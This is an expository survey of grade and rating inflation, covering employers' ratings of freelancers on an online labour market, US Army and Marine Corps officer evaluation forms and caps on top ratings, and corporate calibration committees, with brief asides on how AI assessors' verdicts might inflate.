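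## Employers' ratings of freelancers on an online labour market

Employers' star ratings of freelancers on one online labour market rose over a long period. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) estimates how much of the rise came from better work and how much from lower standards. It does so using two other measures of what employers thought. One is the written comments they left with the stars, and the other is a score they gave for a while, knowing the freelancer would never see it.

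The unnamed platform lets employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a job ends, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including skill and communication, and the platform combines the scores into one public rating. The worker rates the employer too. Neither sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed, so neither can retaliate for a bad rating. About 82% of employers who could leave feedback did so.

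The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 by May 2016, with roughly half a star of that rise in 2007 alone. The share of jobs with a perfect 5 rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings below 3 stars, once nearly 30% of the total, almost disappeared. Filippas, Horton and Golden report in slides on *Reputation Inflation* that the data cover more than five million transactions.

The published version of *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) reports that buyers' ratings of sellers rose substantially on this platform and in four other marketplaces: a rival labour market, a home-rental site, a site for borrowing durable goods and a market for local services.

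### Better work or lower standards

Ratings can rise because different people start using a platform. To check this, Filippas and colleagues split the data in several ways and found a similar rise each time. Employers rating their first worker gave higher scores in later years, and so did experienced employers. Scores rose for jobs under $100 and over $1,000, and whether or not the employer and freelancer had worked together before. Employers who gave high star ratings with lukewarm comments were also no more likely than others to stay on the platform.

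These checks don't rule out the possibility that everyone got better at online work. To test this, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on 1,492 early comments to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to comments from later years. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over the decade, but the ratings predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. If comments kept their meaning, better work accounted for 0.29 stars of the rise and inflation for the other 0.61, or about 68%. With a model trained on a larger set of later comments, the estimate of inflation's share was 57%.

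They also compared 7,300 matched pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015, and found that the same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in the later year. Average ratings had risen by 0.21 stars, so about half of that rise was inflation. In the most striking example, from Filippas, Horton and Golden's (2020) revision of *Reputation Inflation*, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

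Filippas and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because praise in comments probably inflates too, with work once called "good" now called "great". But another bias pushes the figures up. Short comments are a noisy measure of satisfaction, and a model that predicts from noisy data tends to underestimate large changes. Suppose the work really improved by 0.4 stars and the model detected only half of any change. It would predict a rise of 0.2 stars, and the other 0.2 would look like inflation. The matched sentences have a similar weakness, since "good job" may refer to a better job when most jobs are better. These weaknesses can't easily explain a whole extra star for terrible work, but they make the exact percentages somewhat uncertain. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, put the share at 35–45%.

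The private scores provide evidence that doesn't depend on the meaning of words. In April 2013 the platform began asking employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answer to the worker or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% of public ratings in the same period were 3 stars or lower. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% gave the worker at least 4 stars in public. Almost no one gave a good private answer and a low public rating. Filippas and colleagues also found that employers who gave bad private feedback were far more likely to leave no public rating.

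In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public rating for the same jobs rose slightly, and the two diverged by 3.5 percentage points. Better work can't easily explain this, because the same employers were judging the same jobs. Filippas and colleagues also tested and rejected other explanations, including that employers had become stricter in private while the work improved. The private scores are therefore good evidence that public standards were slipping in 2014, but they can't show how far standards had fallen since 2007, when ratings rose fastest.

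### Why employers round up

An employer who is disappointed with a freelancer has several reasons to give 5 stars anyway. A bad rating can keep the worker from getting future jobs, and many employers don't want to do that to someone. The worker may complain, or refuse to change the work later if the employer needs it. Other freelancers may avoid an employer with a reputation for harsh ratings. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

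All this explains why ratings are too high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues propose that the rise works like a ratchet. When the average is 3.7, a worker with 4 stars looks better than most. Some employers round a 3 up to a 4 to spare the worker, which raises the average. A 4 then looks ordinary and a 3 does more harm than before, so more employers round up. Once the average reaches 4.85, a 4 looks bad, and an employer who thought the work was decent has to give a 5 to avoid harming the worker. The process stops when nearly everyone has the top score.

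The formal model behind this story only partly supports it. In the model, an employer gets a benefit *b* from telling the truth. A bad rating lowers the worker's later pay by Δw, and the employer feels a share *c* of that loss, through guilt or the worker's reaction. After bad work, the employer gives a good rating if *b* ≤ *c*Δw.

Filippas and colleagues illustrate the model with a market in which half the workers are strong and succeed at 80% of jobs, while the other half succeed at 20%. If every employer rates honestly, a worker with a good rating has an 80% chance of being strong and an expected success rate of 68%, compared with 32% for a worker with a bad rating. Pay follows expected success, so the penalty for a bad rating, Δw, is 0.36. If almost every employer gives good ratings regardless of performance, the next employer learns almost nothing from a good rating and expects its holder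 to succeed at about 50% of jobs. A bad rating still implies 32%, because only an honest employer would give one, so the penalty falls by half to about 0.18.

In this version, a bad rating does less relative harm as ratings inflate, so employers have less reason to round up. An employer with *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.4 would round up in the honest market, where the loss from honesty is 0.144, but would tell the truth in the inflated one, where it is 0.072. Ratings still rise at first, because the model assumes that everyone starts honest and that employers begin to round up only after a bad experience. The rise slows as the penalty shrinks, and it can stop well before all scores reach the top. The platform's ratings did climb quickly in 2007 and more slowly afterwards.

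To produce a ratchet, Filippas and colleagues add a third kind of outcome in an appendix, a disaster that only weak workers cause and that employers always report. As employers stop reporting ordinary failures, disasters account for a growing share of bad ratings, so a bad rating becomes stronger evidence that a worker is weak. If weak workers cause a disaster in 10% of jobs, the chance that a badly rated worker is strong falls from 20% when every employer is honest to about 11% when only one in ten still reports ordinary failures. A good rating also loses value, and with these numbers it loses more than a bad rating does, so the gap between the two narrows. With other numbers the gap widens. The ratchet is a plausible account of how people behave on such platforms, and it resembles the way emergency physicians came to avoid the low third, but ratings would rise in much the same way without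 it.

### When the private scores became public

The platform found the private scores more informative about workers than the public ones, and believed it had solved the problem. In March 2015 it announced that it would show employers an average of each worker's private scores on the worker's profile. The average would be updated only after five new scores had come in, so that workers couldn't tell which employer had given which score.

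Private scores started to rise straight away, but the scores that a model predicted from the written comments did not, which suggests that employers were no happier with the work. Filippas and colleagues estimate that the gap between actual and predicted scores widened by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, and by about the same when they compared each employer's ratings only with that employer's earlier ones. Part of the increase was immediate, and the gap then grew by 0.011 points a month. At that rate, the average score would reach 10 in about seven years.

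That forecast extends a trend of little more than a year in a straight line, and the scores would probably rise more slowly as they neared the top. The average was already above 9 before the change, so the employers had been candid only in comparison with their public ratings. Even so, the timing is hard to explain by anything but the announcement. Employers had given franker answers for almost two years, under one question and then the other, and stopped when the answers could affect a worker's prospects.

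The change also gives some idea of why employers avoid giving low scores. If they had feared only retaliation, grouping the scores in batches of five to hide each employer's score should have kept them honest. Since the scores rose anyway, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers largely wanted to avoid harming the worker. They also mention that workers may have begun telling employers how much the private scores now mattered and asking for high ones. Workers could apply this pressure before the employer rated them, without ever learning the score.

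Retaliation has some effect on ratings elsewhere. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* describes a large experiment in which Airbnb hid reviews until both host and guest had written one. Both retaliation and ratings fell. But Filippas and colleagues cite a drop of only 1.5 percentage points in the share of 5-star reviews, and the platform they studied had hidden ratings in this way from the start.

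A platform may also be slow to correct inflated ratings. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* studied a site that changed how it displayed ratings in one neighbourhood. The change raised the ratings there, and the paper found that purchases and sales increased.

### How much information was lost

If ratings reflect ability, a worker's scores on different jobs should be similar. Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings within each quarter was not explained by which worker was rated. That share rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016, so a single rating carried much less information about the worker. The calculation assumes that workers differed as much in ability in 2016 as in 2007. If the weakest had left the platform, the share would have risen without any inflation, as in the example where AI systems improve and verdicts carry less information.

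Readers can make up for ratings that each reveal little if they have enough of them. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) estimates that on eBay, where ratings are also heavily skewed, a seller's record after 25 transactions identifies the seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. An AI model gets far fewer than 25 independent assessments before its developer replaces it.

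### Would AI assessors do the same?

Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when the rater is an institution, such as a health inspectorate, because little of the harm to the rated party falls on the rater. AI assessors probably feel less guilt too, because few will sympathise with a large AI company as they would with a freelancer who may lose a month's income over a bad rating. But unlike health inspectors, most AI assessors need permission from the company they rate to return, so the main risk of giving a bad rating is losing that permission. Hiding scores in batches was meant to remove this kind of risk, but it would hardly help AI assessors, because the developer knows who wrote each report.

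Raters may also have more reason to be honest when they are named. Yelp publishes the spread of scores each reviewer has given, and its ratings appear less bunched at the top than those on labour platforms. An AI assessor with a public record of verdicts could similarly earn trust by being strict, as long as readers check the record and the assessor doesn't lose access to AI systems as a result.

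The length of AI reports also offers some protection. On the labour platform, written comments inflated less than star ratings. Filippas and colleagues think this is because workers can't easily complain about the tone of a comment and employers can't easily use comments to compare workers. Both reasons apply to a long technical report. They also note that comments were harder to find than stars and that many employers wouldn't have bothered to read them, so an honest comment had few consequences. An AI report has no star rating, so buyers and journalists will look for a sentence that sums it up. That sentence may come under the same pressure as a star rating, and an assessor could describe every fault accurately but still make the conclusion too favourable.

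A researcher could look for this by adapting the comparison of identical sentences. They would find the same fault in early and late reports, such as a safeguard that failed after a few hours of attack, and check whether the conclusions in the later reports are milder. There would be far fewer than 7,300 pairs, since Casper and colleagues found only a few hundred evaluation reports. Adverse findings were also still common in those reports, so one doesn't yet stand out the way a 3-star rating does on a platform where 85% of jobs get 5 stars.

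Many assessors now report to the developer in confidence, much as employers gave their private scores to the platform. Once the Illinois audits become public in 2028, a bad one could seriously harm a company. If auditors respond as the employers did after March 2015, their verdicts will become milder soon after publication begins. To detect the change, researchers would need candid verdicts on similar questions from before 2028, but confidential contracts prevent them from seeing most of those.

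## Caps on top ratings in US Army officer evaluations

Since 1997, the US Army has evaluated its officers under a forced distribution, a rule that limits the share of subjects who may receive each rating. A senior officer who rates captains must put fewer than half of them in the top box, and headquarters checks the count whenever a report comes in. The Army adopted this rule after seventy years of trying other remedies for inflated ratings. Employers on the labour platform had no such limit, and by 2016 most jobs earned 5 stars.

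### A succession of forms

Central boards decide Army officers' promotions. Their members mostly don't know the candidates and have to rely on written reports. Regular reports began in 1890, and by 1891 the Army had noticed that some raters were harsher than others. *U.S. Army Officer Perceptions of the New OER (DA Form 67-8)* (Hardy and Harker, 1982) traces the later report forms up to the time of writing.

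| Form | In use from | Main feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1924 | Standard verbal ratings | Useless to boards by the Second World War |
| 67-1 | 1947 | Raters chose phrases without knowing their value | Less inflation, but officers rejected it |
| 67-2 to 67-4 | 1950–56 | Scores averaged over five, later seven, years | Losing validity and acceptance by 1958 |
| 67-5 | 1961 | Raters had to justify the highest and lowest scores | Inflated |
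| 67-6 | 1968 | Raters ranked officers against their peers | Many raters skipped the ranking |
| 67-7 | 1973 | Open numerical scores | Inflated in under two years |
| 67-8 | 1979 | Each report showed the senior rater's past ratings | Lasted 18 years, with many top ratings by the end |
| 67-9 | 1997 | Senior raters' top box capped below half | Replaced in 2014 |
| 67-10 | 2014 | Cap extended to immediate supervisors | Still in use |

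According to the U.S. Army's *The New Officer Efficiency Reporting System* (1963), almost all officers were rated "Superior" or "Excellent" in the last years of the first form, and "Excellent" had come to mean something like "Same as Most Officers".

Ratings also rose repeatedly in peacetime, not just after a world war, when officers might really have been excellent. A 1972 study quoted by Hardy and Harker found that a new form could lower ratings briefly before they climbed again. Tate (1978), who had run the Army's evaluation branch, reports in *Behavioral Effects of Officer Evaluation in the US Army* that ratings on the 67-7 form were inflated by November 1974, less than two years after its introduction. Scores on different forms aren't directly comparable, but an officer corps can't improve enough in two years to make a new scale useless, so much of the rise must have come from raters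 lowering their standards.

The 1947 form did better than most. Raters picked descriptions from a list without knowing which ones earned a high score, so they couldn't easily inflate scores on purpose. The Army tried the form on more than 7,700 officers and compared the scores with the average judgement of each officer's superiors, subordinates and associates. The new form matched that judgement more closely than the old one. But raters complained that often none of the descriptions fitted the officer, and they disliked not knowing what score they were giving. The Army dropped the form after three years.

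In 1961 the Army began to require facts to support every highest or lowest score, much as the emergency physicians' website has prompted raters for a justification since 2024. Army ratings inflated anyway. Top marks fell sharply in the website's first season, but the Army's experience suggests the effect could fade once raters get used to writing justifications.

The 1968 form asked raters to rank each officer among others of the same grade in similar jobs. About 40% found reasons not to, and 43% of the rest ranked the officer first or second. Hardy and Harker treat the 43% as a sign of inflation, but whether it is depends on the size of the groups. Honest raters would rank half the officers in a group of four first or second, but only a fifth in a group of ten. The refusals are better evidence that the ranking had failed, and the Army abandoned it after 18 months.

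### Why raters protected their officers

Army raters came to fear using the second box because a rare mark alarms its readers, which is also why emergency physicians avoid the low third. If 95% of majors get the top box, a promotion board will see a solid major who gets the second box as one of the worst 5%.

Officers in other services had the same fear. A U.S. Naval Institute (1987) article on the Marine Corps describes a belief that one bad report would keep a reserve lieutenant from a regular career, and that a captain without a consistently strong record would not make major. The article also attributes inflated ratings to commanders having to both judge their officers and keep them motivated.

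The pressure to inflate ratings grew as the Army shrank. Hamilton (2002), in *The Effects of Multiple Constraints on the Army's New Officer Evaluation Report*, writes that many raters feared an average or even above-average report might get a good officer removed, so they rated good officers as excellent. Because this fear was growing, it can explain why ratings kept rising, not only why they were high.

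A single rater who became strict would have harmed only their own officers, so the solution had to apply to every rater at once. Before introducing the cap, the Army showed several possible forms to 725 senior raters, and 85% preferred the one it adopted. Army officials supplied that figure, but it is plausible because a rater who would exceed a limit if nobody checked may still want one that applies to everybody. Similarly, the school in the grading model would gain if it could commit to honest grades.

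### How headquarters enforces the cap

Several superiors rate each officer, and the last of them, the senior rater, has the most influence on the officer's career. In 1979 the Army tried to restrain senior raters by publishing their records. Headquarters printed a profile beside each new mark, showing how the senior rater had marked every officer of that grade, and put a copy of the rating history in the senior rater's personnel file. Emergency medicine's letters include similar information about a department, but it doesn't go into the letter writer's career record.

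Army officials said in the early 1980s that this form was curbing inflation better than its predecessors. Hamilton, who had worked as a recorder for promotion boards, says that by the mid-1990s an unusually large number of officers were getting the top block, but that board members were more than satisfied with the information they had. If so, the profiles let boards interpret inflated marks, and the Army acted mainly because it feared that selection would become harder later.

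The 1997 form kept the profile and added a limit on top ratings. The senior rater ticked one of four boxes and sent the report to headquarters, which counted how many of that rater's reports for the same grade had the top box ticked. If fewer than half did, headquarters labeled a top-box report "above center of mass". Otherwise, it labeled the report "center of mass". Under the U.S. Army's *AR 623-105*, the regulation for this form, headquarters put the label over the tick, so a senior rater who ignored the limit couldn't pass the inflated mark on to the board.

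The first top mark counts regardless of the senior rater's profile. A second counts only if the senior rater has also given at least three lower marks, because top marks must make up less than half of the total and two out of four is exactly half. Each further top mark requires one more lower mark.

When just under half of officers are in the top box and the rest are in the next one, a mark can carry almost one bit of information, the most that two grades allow. If 96% were in the top box, a mark could carry only 0.24 bits. A stricter cap of 10% would allow at most 0.47 bits, less than the Army's cap, but would better identify the very best officers. Boards also see many reports on each officer, so they can tell someone with five top marks from someone with one.

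The 2014 form extended the cap to the rater, usually the officer's immediate supervisor. According to a National Guard account, raters may now mark fewer than half of the officers in a grade as "excels", and senior raters face the same limit on "most qualified". To help raters with few subordinates, a U.S. Army briefing provided for a starting credit of three lower marks, which lets a rater give the top mark to both of the first two officers rated.

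George Piccirilli, an evaluation official at Human Resources Command, said in the U.S. Army's *Army to change Officer Evaluation Reports* that, for the first time, inflated ratings were not the reason for a new form. But a U.S. Army summary of the same reform says the new rater profile would "stem inflation". Both may be right, because senior raters had a cap and raters had none, so inflation could have continued in the raters' part of the report. The U.S. Army's *DA PAM 623-3* (2025) still includes the headquarters label and profile reports for both raters and senior raters.

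### Saving top marks

The cap limits how many officers get the top rating, but the senior rater still decides which ones. Hamilton interviewed four brigade commanders, who described using their top ratings where they would help most. One thought of each as a "silver bullet" for a deserving officer about to face a promotion board. An officer whom a board had already selected for promotion and staff college could do without one. Another commander said that an officer's file needed a "heartbeat", an occasional top rating among ordinary ones, to keep a career going. Officers felt they had to tell a busy senior rater when their board was due.

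Hamilton gives an example of how this can mislead a board. A colonel ranks major B first among five, A second and C third. The colonel has two top marks to give and gives the second to C, who needs it more than A. The next colonel, who rewards only performance, ranks the three in the same order and gives the one top mark left to B. A now has two ordinary reports, while C has one top mark and one ordinary report, though both colonels thought A was better than C.

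The interviews show that some commanders did this, but not how many, and Hamilton was a critic of the form. Evans, Bae and Roy provide broader evidence from promotion board results, finding that seniority plays a significant role in whether an officer gets a top evaluation. This could happen because raters save top marks for officers close to promotion or because officers improve with experience, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

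Boards can sometimes detect the practice. In U.S. Marine Corps feedback on promotions, board members said they had noticed raters who gave a Marine low marks and then a high one just before the board met. They could see this because the same rater had written all the reports, so it would be harder to spot if the Marine had just moved to a new unit.

### Small groups and strong groups

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem of small groups. Suppose half of all captains deserve a top mark, the Army assigns captains to units at random, and every senior rater ranks them correctly. A senior rater with four captains and no previous record of rating captains can give only one top mark, so on average about 53% of the deserving captains don't get one. In later years, the same rater can give two top marks to each new group of four, and the share drops to about 19%. A new rater with 50 captains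 can give 24 top marks, and only about 8% of the deserving captains don't get one.

In the new rater's group of four, a captain with the top mark has a 94% chance of deserving it, but 35% of the captains without one deserve it too. Capping a small group therefore shifts doubt from good marks, where inflation puts it, to ordinary ones. An assessor who rates only a few AI developers would face this problem under any quota.

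Officers soon adapted. One of Hamilton's colonels encouraged them to work for senior raters with large profiles, and some phoned a prospective boss's staff to ask how many top marks were available. Brigade commanders became the senior raters for every captain in their brigades. They could then give top marks to more of the captains commanding companies, because they could give the ordinary marks to staff captains in the same pool. Hamilton objects that this rated captains on the job they held rather than how well they did it. The larger pool probably also moved the decision further from the people who saw a captain's work every day.

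Groups of strong officers have the same problem at any size, because headquarters counts the marks without knowing how good the officers are. Hamilton expected capable officers to avoid demanding posts they had once wanted, because officers in those posts often had few peers and so little chance of a top mark.

When the brigade commanders couldn't spare a top mark for an excellent officer, they also tried to show the officer's quality in the comments, which they expected boards to read closely. On the labour platform, comments inflated less than stars, but the Army caps only the top ratings, so its comments may well be the part that inflates.

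### Marks relative to the rater's own past

The Marine Corps replaced its inflated reports in 1999 and chose not to cap the main mark. The reporting senior, usually the officer's direct superior, scores the officer from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities such as initiative and judgement. The average of these scores then becomes a relative value, which compares it with every report the same person has written on officers of that rank:

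relative value = 90 + 10 × (officer's average − rater's mean) / (rater's highest average − rater's mean)

The relative value can't fall below 80. If a rater's mean is 4.0 and the highest average so far is 4.8, an officer with 4.4 gets a relative value of 95. If another rater's mean is 4.4, the same score gets a 90. Adding a point to everyone's score doesn't change the relative values, because the extra point cancels out.

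*An Evaluation of the Fitness Report System for Marine Officers* (Clemens, Malone and colleagues, 2012) analysed all officer reports from January 1999 to August 2011. Average scores within each rank rose by at most about 0.4 points up to 2003, fell between 2004 and 2008, and then stayed mostly level. Part of the early rise may have reflected real performance in Afghanistan and Iraq. The rise was largest for qualities that matter in combat, such as courage, and officers with a combat report scored higher on those qualities.

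The same form includes a second mark that offers a partial comparison. The reviewing officer, who is senior to the first rater (the reporting senior), marks each officer from 1 to 8. The form shows the intended distribution as a "Christmas tree", with few officers at the top, but nobody enforces it and the mark isn't converted to a relative value. Lieutenant colonels averaged 6, which is meant for "one of the few exceptionally qualified Marines". Between 1999 and 2011, reviewing officers' marks rose by 0.8 points for second lieutenants and 0.6 for captains, while reporting seniors' scores for those ranks ended only slightly higher than they began.

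This suggests that the relative value removes much of the reason to inflate, but the two marks also differ in other ways. Reporting seniors must justify in writing any score of 6 or 7 on a single quality. Clemens and colleagues think this keeps the averages of majors and lieutenant colonels from going much above 5. They also knew of no formal training for reviewing officers. The comparison still shows that a picture of the intended distribution does little by itself, as the emergency physicians found with their percentile bands.

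Clemens and colleagues were more worried that reporting seniors' scores had become less spread out in every rank. This could be compression, but it could also be harmless. If strict and lenient raters had moved closer together, the overall spread would shrink even if each rater still separated good officers from weak ones. The formula can also turn a rater's scores that all lie between 4.3 and 4.5 into relative values from 80 to 100, but this is risky because it stretches careless differences as much as real ones.

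The relative value also corrects for consistent leniency better than for inflation over time. If a rater becomes more generous every year, recent officers score above the rater's old average and look better than equally good officers from earlier years. Clemens and colleagues found that raters gave higher scores the longer they had been rating a rank. About a third of that increase came from experience as a rater, and most of the rest from being more senior. Officers also scored between 0.1 and 0.2 points lower on their first report from a new superior than on later ones. Many had just started a new job and may have improved afterwards, but instructors at the Marines' officer school also taught that scores should rise over time.

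New raters are also a difficulty in the Marine Corps, which calculates a relative value only after a rater has written three reports on officers of the same rank. Among reports by superiors who had seen enough of an officer to give scores, 84% had a relative value by the time the officer was promoted or left. Requiring five reports would make the comparison more reliable but reduce that share to 69%.

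Clemens and colleagues judged that the system was working well overall, and the scores agreed with other indicators of officers' quality. But they found possible signs of bias: white reporting seniors gave slightly lower scores to black officers, and black reporting seniors gave slightly lower scores to white officers, after allowing for several other differences. A relative value can't correct this because it compares officers rated by the same person.

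### Forced distributions in experiments

The Army and the Marine Corps each changed their system for everyone at once, so neither offers a proper control group. In a controlled experiment reported in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013), people did a real task for a bonus that depended on a supervisor's rating. Some supervisors could rate as they liked, while others had to give different grades to different workers. Productivity was about 6% to 12% higher under this forced distribution, though the gain was less clear when participants had already worked under free ratings.

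The gain disappeared when workers could harm each other's work. The forced distribution then led to sabotage and lower performance, according to a summary by Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021). A worker can move up a fixed ranking either by doing better or by making a colleague do worse. In a field study, Pull and Glökler (2020) also warn that forced distributions might make employees less cooperative. Captains in one brigade depend on each other far more than people doing separate tasks in a laboratory, so the sabotage result is probably more relevant to the Army.

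The experiment measured how hard people worked, and harder work doesn't prove that the ratings were more accurate. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith simulated a different benefit, the improvement in a company's workforce when it repeatedly fires its lowest-rated staff and hires replacements. According to a Newswise release, the average potential of the workforce rose by about 16% a year for the first two years, 2% in year six and 1% in year ten, with no improvement after year 20. The largest gain, 48%, came from combining many dismissals with reliable ratings.

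The gains shrink because the weakest people leave first. Later rounds remove staff who are only slightly worse than their colleagues, and may be no worse than their replacements. A forced distribution is most useful when the differences between people are large, but it requires the same number of low ratings even when the differences are small. In a follow-up simulation, *A new hope for rank and yank* (2011), a probation period before dismissal kept some of the gains and could make the system seem fairer.

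### Limits for federal executives

The US civil service recently adopted the Army's remedy, a cap on top ratings, for its most senior managers, the Senior Executive Service. Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025) reports that 96% of them received top ratings in 2023 and less than 1% fell below "fully successful". *New Senior Executive Service Performance Appraisal System* (2025), from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), cites an earlier government study in which about 85% received high ratings. If both figures cover the same rating levels, ratings rose over the decade, but the figures don't measure whether the executives improved.

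Until 2025, federal rules prohibited forced distributions for these executives. OPM lifted the ban from 15 October that year in *Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025), arguing that most executives got the highest ratings despite documented failings in the service. Reports of failings suggest that some ratings were too generous, but don't show how many. OPM's director, Kupor, announced a cap for fiscal year 2026 in *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025).

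That year ended on 30 September 2026, so it is too early to judge how the cap affects the way agencies manage or promote executives. A lower share of top ratings would show only that agencies had followed the rule. The Army's history suggests checking whether the same executives keep earning top ratings or managers rotate the ratings among their staff, and whether executives in small agencies get fewer top ratings than equally good executives in large departments.

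Meanwhile, in February 2026, OPM proposed extending the idea to other federal employees by lifting the ban for them as well. FedManager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle* reports that the agency is applying its new rating rules to the current cycle. In 2024, 43% of employees below the senior level got the highest of five ratings. The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, objects that managers will rate staff against one another instead of on each person's own ability. The objection is strongest in small offices, where a good employee may miss a top rating only because two colleagues are better.

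## Calibration committees in company appraisals

A cap on top marks limits a strong group of officers as tightly as a weak one, because headquarters only counts the marks. Many companies instead use a calibration panel, usually called a calibration committee, in which managers compare their draft ratings, judge which ones are too high, and can change them before they become final. Hastings (2011), in *Survey*, reported a poll in which 54% of human resources professionals said their organisation held calibration sessions.

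Committees do bring ratings down. They can also crowd ratings together, and supervisors who want to protect their staff can find ways around them.

### From draft to final rating

*How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2020) describes the procedure at a large professional services firm. Over the year, project leaders rate each employee on each project. The employee's supervisor collects those ratings, asks the project leaders for informal comments, meets the employee and arrives at a draft rating from 1 to 5. The supervisors in an office then meet with the partners, and each supervisor presents their own staff. Colleagues who worked with the same people add what they saw, and the group looks at records such as overtime and hours billed to clients. The group agrees on a final rating for each employee, which affects raises and bonuses,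 and then chooses whom to promote. The supervisors then leave, and those who remain rate them.

The details of calibration vary between organisations. Under East Carolina University's *Calibration Guide* (2019), supervisors estimate ratings in early to mid April and meet later that month to compare employees in similar positions. In the multinational company that Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019) studied in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, committee members were generally managers one level above the supervisors. They first agreed on what performance each rating required, then went through all the employees in a bonus pool of similar staff.

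Calibration committees can overrule a supervisor's rating, although their members have rarely watched the employee work. In *Why Managers Shouldn't Have the Final Say in Performance Reviews*, Demeré and colleagues argue that supervisors know their own staff but don't know how their ratings compare with anyone else's. The committee can make that comparison because it sees all the ratings side by side.

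### One company over three years

The data came from the company's internal audit department. According to Emory Business' *Performance Ratings* (2018), they cover three years in which 110 supervisors gave more than 1,300 ratings to over 680 employees, and 12 committees reviewed the ratings.

The committees left three-quarters of the draft ratings unchanged. When they changed a rating, they lowered it about 80% of the time, and the cuts were larger than the increases. For 1,300 ratings, that is roughly 260 cuts and 65 increases. Committees were more likely to cut ratings from supervisors who rated above the average and to raise ratings from those who rated below it. The average rating fell, and an employee's rating depended less on which supervisor they had.

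More consistent ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. A supervisor with a high average may be lenient or may have a better team, and a committee that trims high averages will sometimes mark down people who deserved their ratings. Unlike the Army's headquarters, though, a committee can listen to an argument for an exception.

The committees were less likely to change the rating of someone far below them in the hierarchy. Demeré and colleagues consider this sensible, because it leaves the decision to the supervisor when the supervisor knows much more than the committee. But lenient ratings of junior staff were probably also more likely to go uncorrected.

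Supervisors partly adopted the committee's standard. If the committee had raised an employee's rating, the supervisor raised the next draft rating by a corresponding amount. If the committee had lowered it, the supervisor lowered the next draft too, but by less than the committee had. A committee that wants to keep ratings down therefore has to keep cutting them.

In an article for SF Magazine, the researchers also describe a survey of the company's employees. High performers tended to find the system fair, while low performers complained of favouritism. The company took this as a sign that the system was working. But people tend to like a system that rates them highly, so the survey is weak evidence that the ratings were right.

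The final ratings also clustered more around the middle than the draft ratings did. Sedatole told Emory Business that this surprised the team, and warned that a company could lose its best people if their ratings looked like everyone else's.

### Less leniency, more compression

An invented example shows how one committee can produce both results. Two supervisors each have five employees, who deserve ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both supervisors avoid the lowest ratings, and one also rates the better employees generously. The committee notices that the generous supervisor's draft ratings average 4.0, compared with 3.4 for the stricter one, and lowers each of the generous supervisor's three highest ratings by one point.

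| What the employee deserves | Generous supervisor's draft | Generous supervisor's staff after the committee | Stricter supervisor's rating, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average: 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The two teams now have the same average, and the overall average has dropped from 3.7 to 3.4, closer to the 3.0 they deserve. But everyone on the generous supervisor's team has a 3 or a 4. The two weakest employees there keep their 3s because a 3 doesn't look suspicious. The best one gets a 4, while an equally good employee on the other team gets a 5.

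Taking a point off all five ratings would have removed more leniency and kept the spread between them. But the committee would have had to know that the 3s were generous too, and only the supervisor had seen those employees closely enough to know.

Real committees also seem to lower mainly the high ratings. At the professional services firm, the draft ratings that the committee lowered had averaged 4.05, compared with 3.60 for those it left alone. SF Magazine attributes the crowding at the multinational company to committees concentrating on ratings that looked too high.

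How much information a reader loses through the committee's changes depends on what the reader knows about the supervisors. Someone who knows how each of the two supervisors rates would learn 1.72 bits on average from a draft rating and 1.45 from a final one. Someone who doesn't know which supervisor gave the rating would learn slightly more from the final one, 1.29 bits instead of 1.25, because it depends less on who gave it. With other numbers, this reader could also learn less from the final rating. Still, a committee is most likely to help readers who don't know the supervisors, such as a central promotion board, and to hurt a manager who has worked with both supervisors for years.

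### Supervisors who protect their staff

A calibration committee relies on information from its members, who have an interest in how their own staff are rated. Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2025), in *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process*, studied 737 employees and 114 supervisors at one company, using its records and a survey. They found evidence that supervisors were strategic about what they told the committee, and that members shared less information as a result. Supervisors who could more easily avoid scrutiny or defend their ratings had fewer ratings changed, and their employees received higher ratings even after the researchers accounted for performance.

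That last adjustment is difficult to make, because performance is what the committee is arguing about. Some persuasive supervisors may be good managers whose staff did better than the available measures showed. But the result is plausible, because committees are under pressure to make enough changes. If a committee has to cut ten ratings, each cut that an influential supervisor prevents may fall on someone else's employee instead. The company's average then looks right, even though individual ratings still depend on how well a supervisor argues.

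People who read the ratings cannot easily correct for this kind of leniency. Before calibration they could suspect that some supervisors were generous, but afterwards the ratings appear to share one standard, even though some employees had a better advocate. In an earlier version of the study, *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings* (2019), Bol and colleagues warn companies not to overestimate the accuracy of calibrated ratings when deciding on promotions.

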